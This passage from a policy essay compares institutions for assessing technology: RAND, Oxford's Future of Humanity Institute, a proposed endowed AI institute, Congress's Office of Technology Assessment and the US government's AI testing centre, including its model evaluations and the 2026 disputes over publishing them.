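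These rules deal well with the conflict of interest RAND had at Douglas, because a centre, unlike Douglas, does not sell aircraft. They do much less to reduce a centre's dependence on its sponsoring agency, which controls the release of classified findings, can let the agreement lapse, and is not obliged to act on the centre's findings.

### The Future of Humanity Institute's work on AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, an entrepreneur who had made a very large gift to Oxford. The grant covered a few researchers for three years. They had no client in government and chose subjects they thought important and neglected. At first they mostly studied the ethics of improving human bodies and minds.

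In 2009 Bostrom began a book on risks to humanity's survival. Its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with theirs and be very hard to stop. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when few academics considered the subject respectable.

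Some of FHI's work resembled conventional long-horizon assessment. Its researchers repeatedly surveyed AI experts about the future of their field. In the 2017 survey, led by Katja Grace, experts expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave some probability to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024) concedes that the experts agreed on little and that there are good reasons to doubt their forecasts. In later surveys, the expected date for human-level AI has mostly moved closer.

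Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman also built a mathematical model of a race to develop advanced AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, the fastest team wins, and a careless winner may cause a disaster. More teams can make the outcome worse, because each has a smaller chance of winning if it is careful. Knowing how rivals are doing can also increase the danger, since a team that learns it is narrowly behind has a strong reason to give up more safety. The model does not predict dates, but it identifies conditions that a government could watch for or try to change.

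In 2017 Allan Dafoe started an AI governance team, which became the institute's largest. The team published work on malicious uses of AI, China's AI industry and ways to share the profits from advanced systems. FHI staff spoke to the British and European parliaments, and several junior researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted FHI £13.3 million, and the staff grew to about 40.

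### Two accounts of the closure

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. Dafoe's team left the university in 2021 and became an independent body, the Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

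FHI's staff blamed the university's administration. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and Bostrom called it "death by bureaucracy", as the Oxford Times reported. Colleagues invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small, already approved grant into the institute's account. Ough gives a more serious example in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. During the first wave of Covid-19, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI and was offered philanthropic money to extend it to the whole world. Accepting the money through the university proved too difficult, partly because the project needed to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

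Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. It told Ough in a statement that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

Much of the case for the faculty's side comes from former FHI staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined as an administrator in 2011, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" on matters that hardly affected its research. In his time, a monthly meeting with the faculty's head of administration was enough to get most things done. Later the faculty complained that staff used the wrong email system and travelled without risk assessments. The institute had also outgrown the faculty, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. In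 August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in a letter saying Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

In January 2023, Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him, investigated, and concluded that August that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. He says Oxford told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The freeze began more than two years before he published the email, so the email cannot have started FHI's troubles, though it left the institute with fewer defenders.

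Both accounts seem largely right. The faculty's rules suited permanent posts in ancient philosophy better than a fast-growing group with temporary staff, and FHI's leaders handled the mismatch badly. Sandberg writes that they did not invest enough in university politics. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional group in the same faculty that also studied large questions about the future, was still open when FHI closed.

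Nobody seems to have shown that Oxford objected to FHI's conclusions about AI. The institute had money, famous readers and complete freedom to publish, but it closed because Oxford no longer wanted to sign its employment contracts. FHI once asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which apparently annoyed the university. Having a rich sponsor did little to help FHI while Oxford controlled its hiring.

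### Wallsten's endowed institute

Scott Wallsten, who runs the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, treats FHI's closure as a reason not to base an institute at a university. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (2026), he proposes a freestanding institute with its own board, ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers and 20 to 30 visitors a year. His detailed budget is $11.6 million a year, about as much as the Office of Net Assessment spent in its lower-spending years.

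Wallsten's main complaint is that people who discuss AI governance lack shared concepts. "AI safety" alone has at least four meanings, so governments that sign the same declaration may have different problems in mind. He wants scholars to spend a decade or more working out, for example, what "strategic stability" means when dozens of countries and companies can copy software in hours. The institute would also publish an annual assessment of whether AI companies' safety policies restrain them, along with models of competition, scenarios for regulators, and reports on governance failures.

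He would put it well away from Washington and Brussels, because scholars who live near politicians start to network with them. The scholars would have no access to proprietary models or training data, so they would not depend on the goodwill of AI companies. In his comparison, "Los Alamos built the bomb and RAND figured out how to live with it."

The money might come from the same companies. Wallsten suggests a $250 million endowment that donors could never take back, with no donor on the board and no donor veto. At a 5 per cent draw, it would yield $12.5 million a year, enough to cover the budget. But in his appendix he assumes no endowment income and suggests combining foundation money, government research grants and membership fees from companies and governments. The endowed institute could publish a harsh assessment of an AI company without losing funding, while the other would have to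 consider how the assessment might affect next year's fees.

Wallsten takes seriously the objections that AI may be too diffuse a problem for any central body of theory and that governments might do better to adapt rules from aviation or arms control. He replies that $12 million a year is a cheap bet against discovering in ten years that nobody did the groundwork. In a later comment piece, *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, he describes this spending as an investment that "nobody is making".

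### How far the RAND analogy holds

Wallsten argues that Wohlstetter and the economist Thomas Schelling did not need enriched uranium to develop deterrence theory. This is convincing for Schelling, who worked mostly at universities, spent about a year at RAND, and wrote *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) largely from logic and public history. Bernard Brodie had set out the basic idea of deterrence at Yale in 1945, before he worked for RAND. An institute without access to secrets could well produce ideas of this kind.

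The analogy is much weaker for Wohlstetter's study. Without information on the B-47's range, the location of the bases and the Air Force's plans for moving its bombers, the study would have shown only that bases near an enemy are risky, which everybody knew. Companies hold most of the equivalent facts about AI, such as how capable the unreleased models are, how quickly they are improving and what happened when a safety rule delayed a product.

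Wallsten's plan depends more on information from inside companies than he acknowledges. A scholar can find loopholes in a company's safety policy by reading it, as outside academics have already done. But to judge whether the policy changes what the company does, or to investigate a failure, the scholar has to know about decisions made inside the company. Wallsten cites the complaint that policymakers can see little of how companies manage risk, and fourteen scholars working from published sources would have the same difficulty.

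The institute would also have no client waiting for its answers. RAND's researchers knew who was responsible for the base plan and could keep briefing those people until they agreed or gave a reason not to. Wallsten would employ one senior person to track upcoming decisions and get papers to the right officials in time, and editors to make the papers readable. It would also hold several workshops a year for officials and company scientists. This is more thought than FHI gave to reaching officials, but officials can easily ignore a paper they did not ask for, even if it arrives at the right time.

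Speed is another difference. According to Wallsten, RAND took about fifteen years to develop its concepts, and bombers and missiles took years to build. The institute he proposes would issue its first major publications in its second or third year and have its basic concepts by its fifth. If it opened in 2027, it would have those concepts around 2031, and some of the most important decisions about AI may have been made without it by then.

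A federally funded centre could have both a client and access to secret information, but the client would be an agency with policies to defend, which is what Wallsten wants to avoid. A more modest version of his plan seems sound. Independent scholars could develop the concepts and people with access to the companies could do the measuring, provided somebody made sure each group read the other's work.

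### Careers outside government

RAND offered its early staff interesting problems, freedom from teaching, and influence. Secret work does little for an academic reputation, but some researchers published openly, as Wohlstetter did in *Foreign Affairs* in 1959. Hitch, Enthoven and Rowen went straight from RAND to the Pentagon, and Andrew Marshall later took charge of net assessment there. The prospect of such a job gives researchers a reason to learn what officials need, and perhaps to avoid offending them.

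FHI went further in removing the usual academic pressures. In its first years, staff had to write conventional papers to satisfy funders, and produced 40 journal articles in under two years, some on subjects they considered unimportant. Once money was plentiful, they had no teaching and less and less pressure to publish in journals. But contracts lasted two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30 per cent were extended. He thinks this filtered out careerists. It also meant that a young researcher's future depended on impressing a few senior colleagues, much as the Office of Net Assessment's contractors had to keep Marshall interested.

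Many former FHI researchers now work for AI companies. Jan Leike, for example, led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. These moves spread the institute's concerns to the people building the systems, but the prospect of a job there also gives anyone assessing those companies a reason to stay on good terms with them. Wallsten's senior scholars would earn $200,000 to $300,000, well below what the industry pays, so they could still be tempted by such jobs. His visitors would be less tempted, since a professor who comes for a semester keeps a tenured job at home.

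### The four tests

RAND had by far the best access, but only while its client trusted it. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that he had copied while working at RAND. The defence secretary responded by putting the Air Force in charge of RAND's classified documents. FHI knew many people at AI companies but had no right to the companies' data, and Wallsten's scholars would deliberately work without such access.

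FHI did best on candour. Its researchers were free to write that AI might end humanity, because nobody with power over them had much stake in what they concluded. RAND told the Air Force that the plan for its bases invited disaster, but it did so in private and had a better plan to offer. An endowed institute should be at least as free as FHI was, if its donors pay the whole endowment at the start.

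RAND had a clearer effect on government decisions than FHI. Its bases study affected where the US nuclear force would operate. FHI changed what many people worried about, and Boris Johnson quoted its researcher Toby Ord at the United Nations in 2021, but it is hard to name a government decision on AI that would have gone differently without the institute. Wallsten thinks the founders of the institution he proposes should redesign or abandon it if its research has not demonstrably informed any decision after five years.

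RAND has survived for nearly eighty years, partly because it took on more clients after its quarrel with the Air Force. FHI began with a three-year grant and lasted nineteen years, and the governance team that left in 2021 outlived it. An endowment would protect an institute if it fell out with a client or its host lost interest, but raising one is difficult. The founders of the Santa Fe Institute, Wallsten's closest model, hoped for $300 million. Four decades later, the institute still has to raise money every year, and it ran deficits in both 2022 and 2023.

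## The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment

From 1974 to 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied the likely effects of new technology on behalf of committees of the US Congress. No president or cabinet secretary controlled it, and its board was split evenly between the two parties. Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 and ended its funding the following year.

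### A board with no majority

In the 1960s Congress voted on large space, weapons and energy programmes that the executive branch proposed, and many of the experts who testified worked for the agencies that wanted the money. Charles Mosher, a Republican, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by those agencies (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). That October Congress passed a law creating the Office of Technology Assessment to give it "early indications" of a technology's probable benefits and harms.

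Three Republicans and three Democrats from each chamber sat on the board, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss them. It could also issue subpoenas. A separate council, mostly of outside scientists and business people, advised the board.

By 1995 OTA had a budget of about $22 million and could employ up to 143 permanent staff. Temporary staff and contractors brought the total to about 200. It completed 755 reports in all, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996).

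A study normally began with a request from a committee's chair, usually together with its senior member from the other party. OTA's staff often suggested the subject. *Reassessing the Office of Technology* (Warner 1984), a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes a Senate aide who said the staff were continually "lobbying" members to ask for studies. The board decided whether to proceed with each request. Its meetings averaged less than an hour because OTA's staff and the members' aides had usually settled any disagreements beforehand.

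A small team ran each study and contracted out large parts of it. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from industry, labour, universities and consumer groups met about three times to criticise the work. Up to 100 outsiders might also review the draft, and the team decided which of their criticisms to accept. The director and the board then approved the report. Each study took one to two years and cost about $500,000 in the mid-1980s.

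OTA's reports compared policy options without recommending one, much as Andrew Marshall's net assessments did. Its staff had good reason to be even-handed, because they had no civil service protection and their jobs depended on members of both parties continuing to want the work. They were proud when opponents in a debate cited the same report.

### The missile defence studies

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. OTA expected Congress to ask about it and hired Ashton Carter, a physicist and former OTA employee, to study the idea. Halfway through his study, a Republican and a Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked OTA to publish his findings before a hearing in April 1984.

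Carter had full access to classified information. The Reagan administration was most interested in destroying missiles while their engines were still burning, when they were hot, easy to see and still carrying all their warheads. The engines of America's MX missile burned for about three minutes, which would give a laser in orbit very little time. But studies for the Pentagon had shown that a missile of about the same size could finish burning in under a minute if its payload were 25 per cent smaller. It would still be inside the atmosphere when its engines stopped, and some beam weapons cannot penetrate the atmosphere. The Soviet Union could therefore weaken a very expensive defence by redesigning its missiles.

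In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defence was so remote that it "should not serve as the basis of public expectation ...". He left open whether a partial defence was worth building and gave the arguments on both sides.

In June the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing errors. John Gibbons, OTA's director, sent it to three outside experts, who praised it, and he refused to withdraw it. Warner objects that all three were already unsympathetic to missile defence. Some senators also suspected that Carter had revealed secrets. One asked the FBI to investigate, but it did not. Orrin Hatch, a Republican on OTA's board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate.

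Warner's best criticism is about procedure. OTA had issued the study as a "background paper", which did not need the board's approval, and it cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking. Board members received it the day before its release. Journalists and politicians then quoted one contractor's conclusion as the verdict of Congress's experts. The conclusion has proved easier to defend than the procedure, since by 1988 the Pentagon's missile defence organisation was saying that it had never aimed for a leakproof shield.

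A later study went through the full process. In a spending law for 1986, Congress ordered OTA to judge whether missile defence, including its software, was feasible. The advisory panel included executives from the arms makers Hughes and McDonnell Douglas as well as well-known critics such as the physicist Richard Garwin. In *SDI* (1988), OTA's staff judged that the first version of the system might stop anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to "a modest fraction" of them. They also saw a significant chance of "catastrophic failure", meaning a loss of at least 90 per cent of performance, the first time the system was used in a war. Large systems such as the telephone network had become dependable only after years of use and repair, and nobody could rehearse a nuclear war realistically. Alongside this finding, the staff printed the Pentagon's reply that testing would be adequate.

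OTA gave Congress the classified version in August 1987. The Pentagon took months to clear a public version and never cleared the last three chapters, on how an enemy might evade or attack the system. OTA published their tables of contents instead, and complained that the decision "stifles rational public debate". The software finding made the news in April 1988, for example in *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* in the Los Angeles Times. Senator Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

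The study's effect is hard to judge. The United States never built that system, but Congress was already giving the programme much less money than its planners wanted. Both sides of the missile defence debate found OTA useful. In 1995 Curt Weldon, a Republican who supported missile defence, told the House that OTA's work on the spread of missiles had helped justify an $800 million increase in missile defence spending.

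### How Congress closed it

The new Republican majority had promised smaller government, and its leaders wanted to start with Congress. Senate Republicans voted in December 1994 to recommend abolishing OTA. Connie Mack, who had helped write the proposal, then became chairman of the subcommittee that controlled OTA's budget. The spending bill for Congress's operations came to $2.2 billion, about $200 million less than the year before, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). OTA's budget equaled roughly a tenth of that cut, and few voters would miss the agency.

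Republicans also argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, could do the same work. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* points out that opponents of OTA had said this before it existed. Neither had OTA's advisory panels or as many scientists, but OTA's neutral tone made the difference hard to explain to members who seldom used OTA.

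The complaint about slowness was stronger. Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, later wrote that reports too often came "well after the decisions had been made". Each Congress lasts two years, so a chair who requested a study in March of the first year might not receive it until after the next election, and might no longer be the chair.

Critics had also accused OTA of bias since at least 1977, when Marjorie Holt, a Republican, resigned from the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the office. Democrats controlled the House throughout OTA's working life before 1995, so they chaired every House committee that could request a study. An evenly split board could not fully correct for that. But little evidence suggests that the findings themselves were slanted, and several conservatives defended them in 1995, including Hatch and Ted Stevens, a Republican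 former board member who had warned in 1984 that highly partisan subjects might lead to OTA's "destruction". Charles Grassley, who would urge the Pentagon to close the Office of Net Assessment thirty years later, also spoke up for OTA. The missile defence quarrel therefore explains less of the closure than it might seem to.

OTA nearly survived. Amo Houghton, the Republican who was due to chair its board, proposed moving it into the Congressional Research Service with $15 million a year. House rules required him to find the money elsewhere in the bill, and he took it from the Library of Congress, which runs the research service. The Librarian of Congress began advising members against the plan. The House first chose Houghton's plan over a rival rescue plan by 228 to 201, the American Institute of Physics reported. It then defeated Houghton's plan by 214 to 213, according to BioWorld, when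 the presiding officer closed the vote as two supporters ran down the aisle. After an uproar, the leadership allowed another vote, and the plan passed by 220 to 204.

The Senate rejected a similar plan by 54 to 45. A final attempt to fund OTA failed on a tied vote in the committee that reconciled the two bills, and the office closed on 29 September 1995.

Board members from both parties had argued for OTA in hearings, in the press and on the floor. But the board only decided which studies went ahead, and OTA's funding depended on the appropriations committees and party leaders. House leaders had not formally appointed their members to the board that year. The board's twelve members knew OTA's work well, but the other 523 members of Congress had less reason to fight for it.

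### The office Congress needed

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created in 1974, survived the same cuts. It too is nonpartisan and often gives members bad news. By law it estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and the budget committees rely heavily on its figures to judge whether a bill breaks Congress's spending limits. If it does, a member can object, and in the Senate overcoming the objection often takes 60 of 100 votes. Under these rules, a chair who wants to pass a bill has to deal with CBO's estimate, even when it is unwelcome.

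In March 1995, while Republicans were preparing to close OTA, Congress gave CBO the extra job of estimating the costs that bills impose on states and businesses. Later that year Republican leaders insisted that President Clinton use CBO's figures in his plan to balance the budget, and they could not easily have argued their case without the agency.

Congress could act without waiting for OTA's reports. The law required OTA to write the 1988 missile defence study, but no rule required members to consider it before they voted on the programme's funding. If Congress had barred spending on deployment until OTA had reported on the software, the programme's supporters would have needed OTA to finish its work.

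OTA's closure suggests that members protect an office more reliably when they need its work to get something done than when they merely think well of it, but one case cannot prove it. A tied committee vote decided OTA's fate, and CBO has other advantages, since it works faster and the new majority could choose a new director for it in 1995. The General Accounting Office and the Congressional Research Service also survived, though members are free to ignore most of what they produce. Both served far more members than OTA did, and the research service answered everyday questions quickly.

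CBO can fill a procedural role because it mainly produces numerical estimates, usually covering the next ten years, that a rule can refer to. It would be much harder to write a rule around an assessment of what AI might do by 2040. Congress can also waive its budget rules when it dislikes the result, so a procedural role may keep an office open without making its findings decisive.

### Technology assessment since 1995

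Congress never repealed the 1972 law, and some members have tried to revive OTA or its work. In 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against a plan to build a similar capability, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). Attempts to restart OTA itself lost 236 to 191 in 2017 and 217 to 195 in 2018, when supporters asked for only $2.5 million, as Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reported. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final law left out the funding.

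Congress has instead built up a team at its auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), starting with a trial study of biometric border controls in 2002. GAO had published only 16 technology assessments by April 2020, compared with OTA's 755 reports of all kinds in a similar period. In 2019 it created a larger science and technology team, which started with 49 staff and planned to grow to as many as 140. Assessment is only part of that team's job, because it also audits federal science programmes. But the team is much harder to abolish than OTA was, because it belongs to an organisation with more than 3,000 employees.

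In April 2025 the team published an assessment of generative AI's effects on people and the environment. It had difficulty drawing firm conclusions, partly because developers do not disclose important technical details. OTA's reviewers and advisory panels would not have solved that problem either.

OTA helped to inspire several foreign bodies, including Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989. POST has a small staff and a board that includes MPs, peers and outside experts. It is best known for its four-page briefings, which avoid OTA's longest delays but leave less room for original analysis. Two notes it published in January 2025 covered AI in mental healthcare, a more immediate subject than the long-term risks of frontier AI.

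### The office on the four tests

OTA had good access to government information. The law required executive agencies to provide it, and OTA's staff could see nuclear weapons secrets. The Pentagon could still decide how much of a classified study to release to the public, as it did in 1988.

OTA was also candid. It published a paper telling Congress that President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative would probably not work as he had described it, and refused to withdraw it under pressure. But the board had to approve every full assessment, and staff cleared proposals with members' aides in advance, so OTA may have dropped some awkward subjects without leaving a record.

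There is more evidence that officials used OTA's work than that they used Global Trends, though much of it comes from people who were trying to save the office. James Walsh, a Republican, told the House that one OTA study had helped the government save $368 million on computers for the Social Security Administration, nearly seventeen times OTA's last budget. Walsh also said that OTA's reports had confirmed the benefits of breast cancer screening for elderly patients. But many reports probably arrived too late to affect the bills that had prompted them.

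OTA outlasted two changes of control in the Senate, in 1981 and 1987, but closed within nine months of the first change in the House. Its statute protected only its legal existence, so Congress could reopen it at any time by appointing a board and funding it.

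## The US government's AI testing centre

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026. It has always belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards for American industry. Its staff test AI models, sometimes before release, but cannot stop a company from releasing one. In 2026 the centre lost two directors and the White House restricted what it could publish.

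### Why a standards agency

NIST has worked on measurement since 1901. For example, it sells jars of peanut butter of precisely known composition so that food laboratories can check their instruments. It does not license products or fine anyone. In January 2023 it published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. When President Biden wanted a body to test frontier AI later that year, NIST had people who knew how to design a fair test, and industry trusted it. The Commerce Department could also set up the institute there without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

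The arrangement also suited AI companies, because giving NIST an unreleased model was much less risky than giving one to a regulator. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart tested new models from both companies and published their findings.

But a company could withdraw whenever it liked, and no agency had to act on a test result. Commerce also exists mainly to promote economic growth, which can conflict with publicising the dangers of an American product, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. (Transformer is a specialist publication. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy when it supported the Future of Humanity Institute.)

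The first dispute over the institute's objectivity began inside NIST. In early 2024 Commerce planned to make Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. Christiano had helped develop a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback at OpenAI, then founded a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities. He had said that the chance of catastrophe might be as high as 50 per cent soon after AI reached human level. In March, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign. They complained that managers had rushed the appointment, and that Christiano's links to effective altruism, a movement whose members had funded much of the work on AI risk, would damage NIST's reputation for neutrality.

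The staff's concern was reasonable, since a measurement agency loses much of its value if people think its scientists have made up their minds in advance. But few people who thought the risks were small had spent years learning to test for them. Commerce appointed Christiano in April 2024, and the staff who threatened to resign don't seem to have done so.

### The 2025 cuts and the first new name

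President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left a few weeks later. In February 2025 the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss nearly 500 probationary employees. New federal staff serve at least a year on probation, so the institute, which was barely a year old, had many of them. NIST eventually dismissed about 70 people, and it is unclear how many worked on AI.

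Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute that June and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, and its staff kept testing. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the institute's staff had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a computer. An attacker who combined the flaws with another trick could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

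The Trump administration changed the centre's public role. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the centre to study Chinese models, including whether they censored answers or repeated Communist Party positions. The centre published its first evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, that September.

### Collin Burns's four days

By April 2026 the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. That month Commerce chose Collin Burns to run CAISI. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and was known for research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

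The White House removed Burns after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Commerce officials gave Mitchell a milder account, in which the department picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. The two accounts are compatible, since onboarding for a government job usually takes more than four days. Commerce said only that it had decided to go in another direction, though Burns's qualifications could not have changed that week. While the government would not let a former Anthropic employee run the testing centre, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was reportedly using the company's most sensitive product, the Mythos Preview model, at the time.

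Commerce replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In May, Commerce took down, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May, about a week after Commerce announced Fall's appointment, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download. The evaluation is a good example of what the centre could tell the public before June.

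The staff treated AI models like students sitting an exam. They pooled the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and estimated an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task. In their formula, the probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The staff then converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That gap of 460 points makes GPT-5.5's odds about 13 times better, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

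DeepSeek's own figures put its model roughly level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can train a model on public questions, even by accident, but not on questions they have never seen.

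The Commerce Department wants to sell American AI, so it had good reason to like this result. To guard against the suspicion that they had picked benchmarks to favour American models, CAISI's staff chose the set before they saw the scores. They also reported the less welcome finding that DeepSeek's model cost less to run than the most comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks.

The eight-month gap is also the closest the centre's public work comes to long-horizon assessment. If it holds, an ability that only a closed American model has in May will probably be in a model anyone can download by the following January, and a government can use those months to prepare. But the gap is an average across five fields, and it could be much shorter in hacking or biology.

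### Executive Order 14409

A month later Trump set up a different system for assessing frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order he signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a secret process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Companies could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

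The order does not mention CAISI. The three departments must consult several bodies, including Commerce, acting through NIST's director. The order also rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models, so the companies remained free to refuse.

There was a reasonable argument for involving the NSA, whose staff know far more about cyberattacks than NIST's do and can work with secret intelligence. But some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June. The Journal mainly reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the order into effect. CAISI was to carry on testing for the government's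 own use.

Officials worried that people would use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That could justify withholding some details, since a description of how testers got past a model's safeguards is useful to criminals. It is a weaker reason for withholding scores like those in the DeepSeek evaluation, which show how capable a model is but don't help anyone misuse it.

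### Mythos and Fable

The new arrangements were first tested within days. Anthropic had limited Mythos to a small group of organisations because it was so good at hacking. In the second week of June, it publicly released Fable, a version with more safeguards. On 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon is a partner of and investor in Anthropic, and Jassy was worried that users could get around the models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them.

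The next day Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. An administration official replied that the company had known about the weakness and released the model anyway, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

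CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the order, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities. Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence, and that the decision resulted from a contest among people the president listened to. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes how Bessent had already persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to take his concerns about Mythos seriously, and was at odds with Cairncross. Cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness, though the order applied only to Anthropic. CAISI was well placed to check the experts' claim because it already ran the same tests on rival companies' models. If it did, nobody has published the result.

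CAISI had more influence on how the dispute ended. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told the company that its changes weren't good enough, so it made more, and the models came back on 1 July. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) attributes this account to a single unnamed US official, who had an interest in making the government look rigorous. The account is still plausible, because the officials faced a different question by then. On 12 June they were deciding whether to act against a company that many of them distrusted, and a phone call from Amazon was enough for them to do so. Two weeks later they needed to know whether a particular repair worked, and they needed testers to find out.

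The National Intelligence Council's estimate on Bosnia had influence for the same reason.

### What the centre has published since June

The halt to publication was partial. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but NIST's own list of releases shows that assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) came out after the halt. The list also includes two guidance documents issued under the CAISSI name. One covers how to respond when something goes wrong while a company is training or testing a model. The other, a draft open for comment until February 2027, covers how to measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task when AI helps them.

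These releases contain less than the centre used to publish. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared in July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.

| | DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fields tested | Cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics | Cyber |
| American models | Three, with names and scores | Mostly an average for an unnamed group |
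| Distance behind | About eight months | "Significantly below" the leaders |
| Cost of use | Compared with an American model | Not covered |

The July assessment still has useful results. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so anyone who downloads it has some chance of breaking into a small, poorly defended network automatically. Some of the difference between the May and July documents has practical causes. The testers had only a week in July, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. But the May document showed that GPT-5.5 was well ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on hacking tasks, while the July one gave readers no way to compare American companies.

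CAISI also has not published its findings from testing Mythos, Fable or OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Objections from Congress

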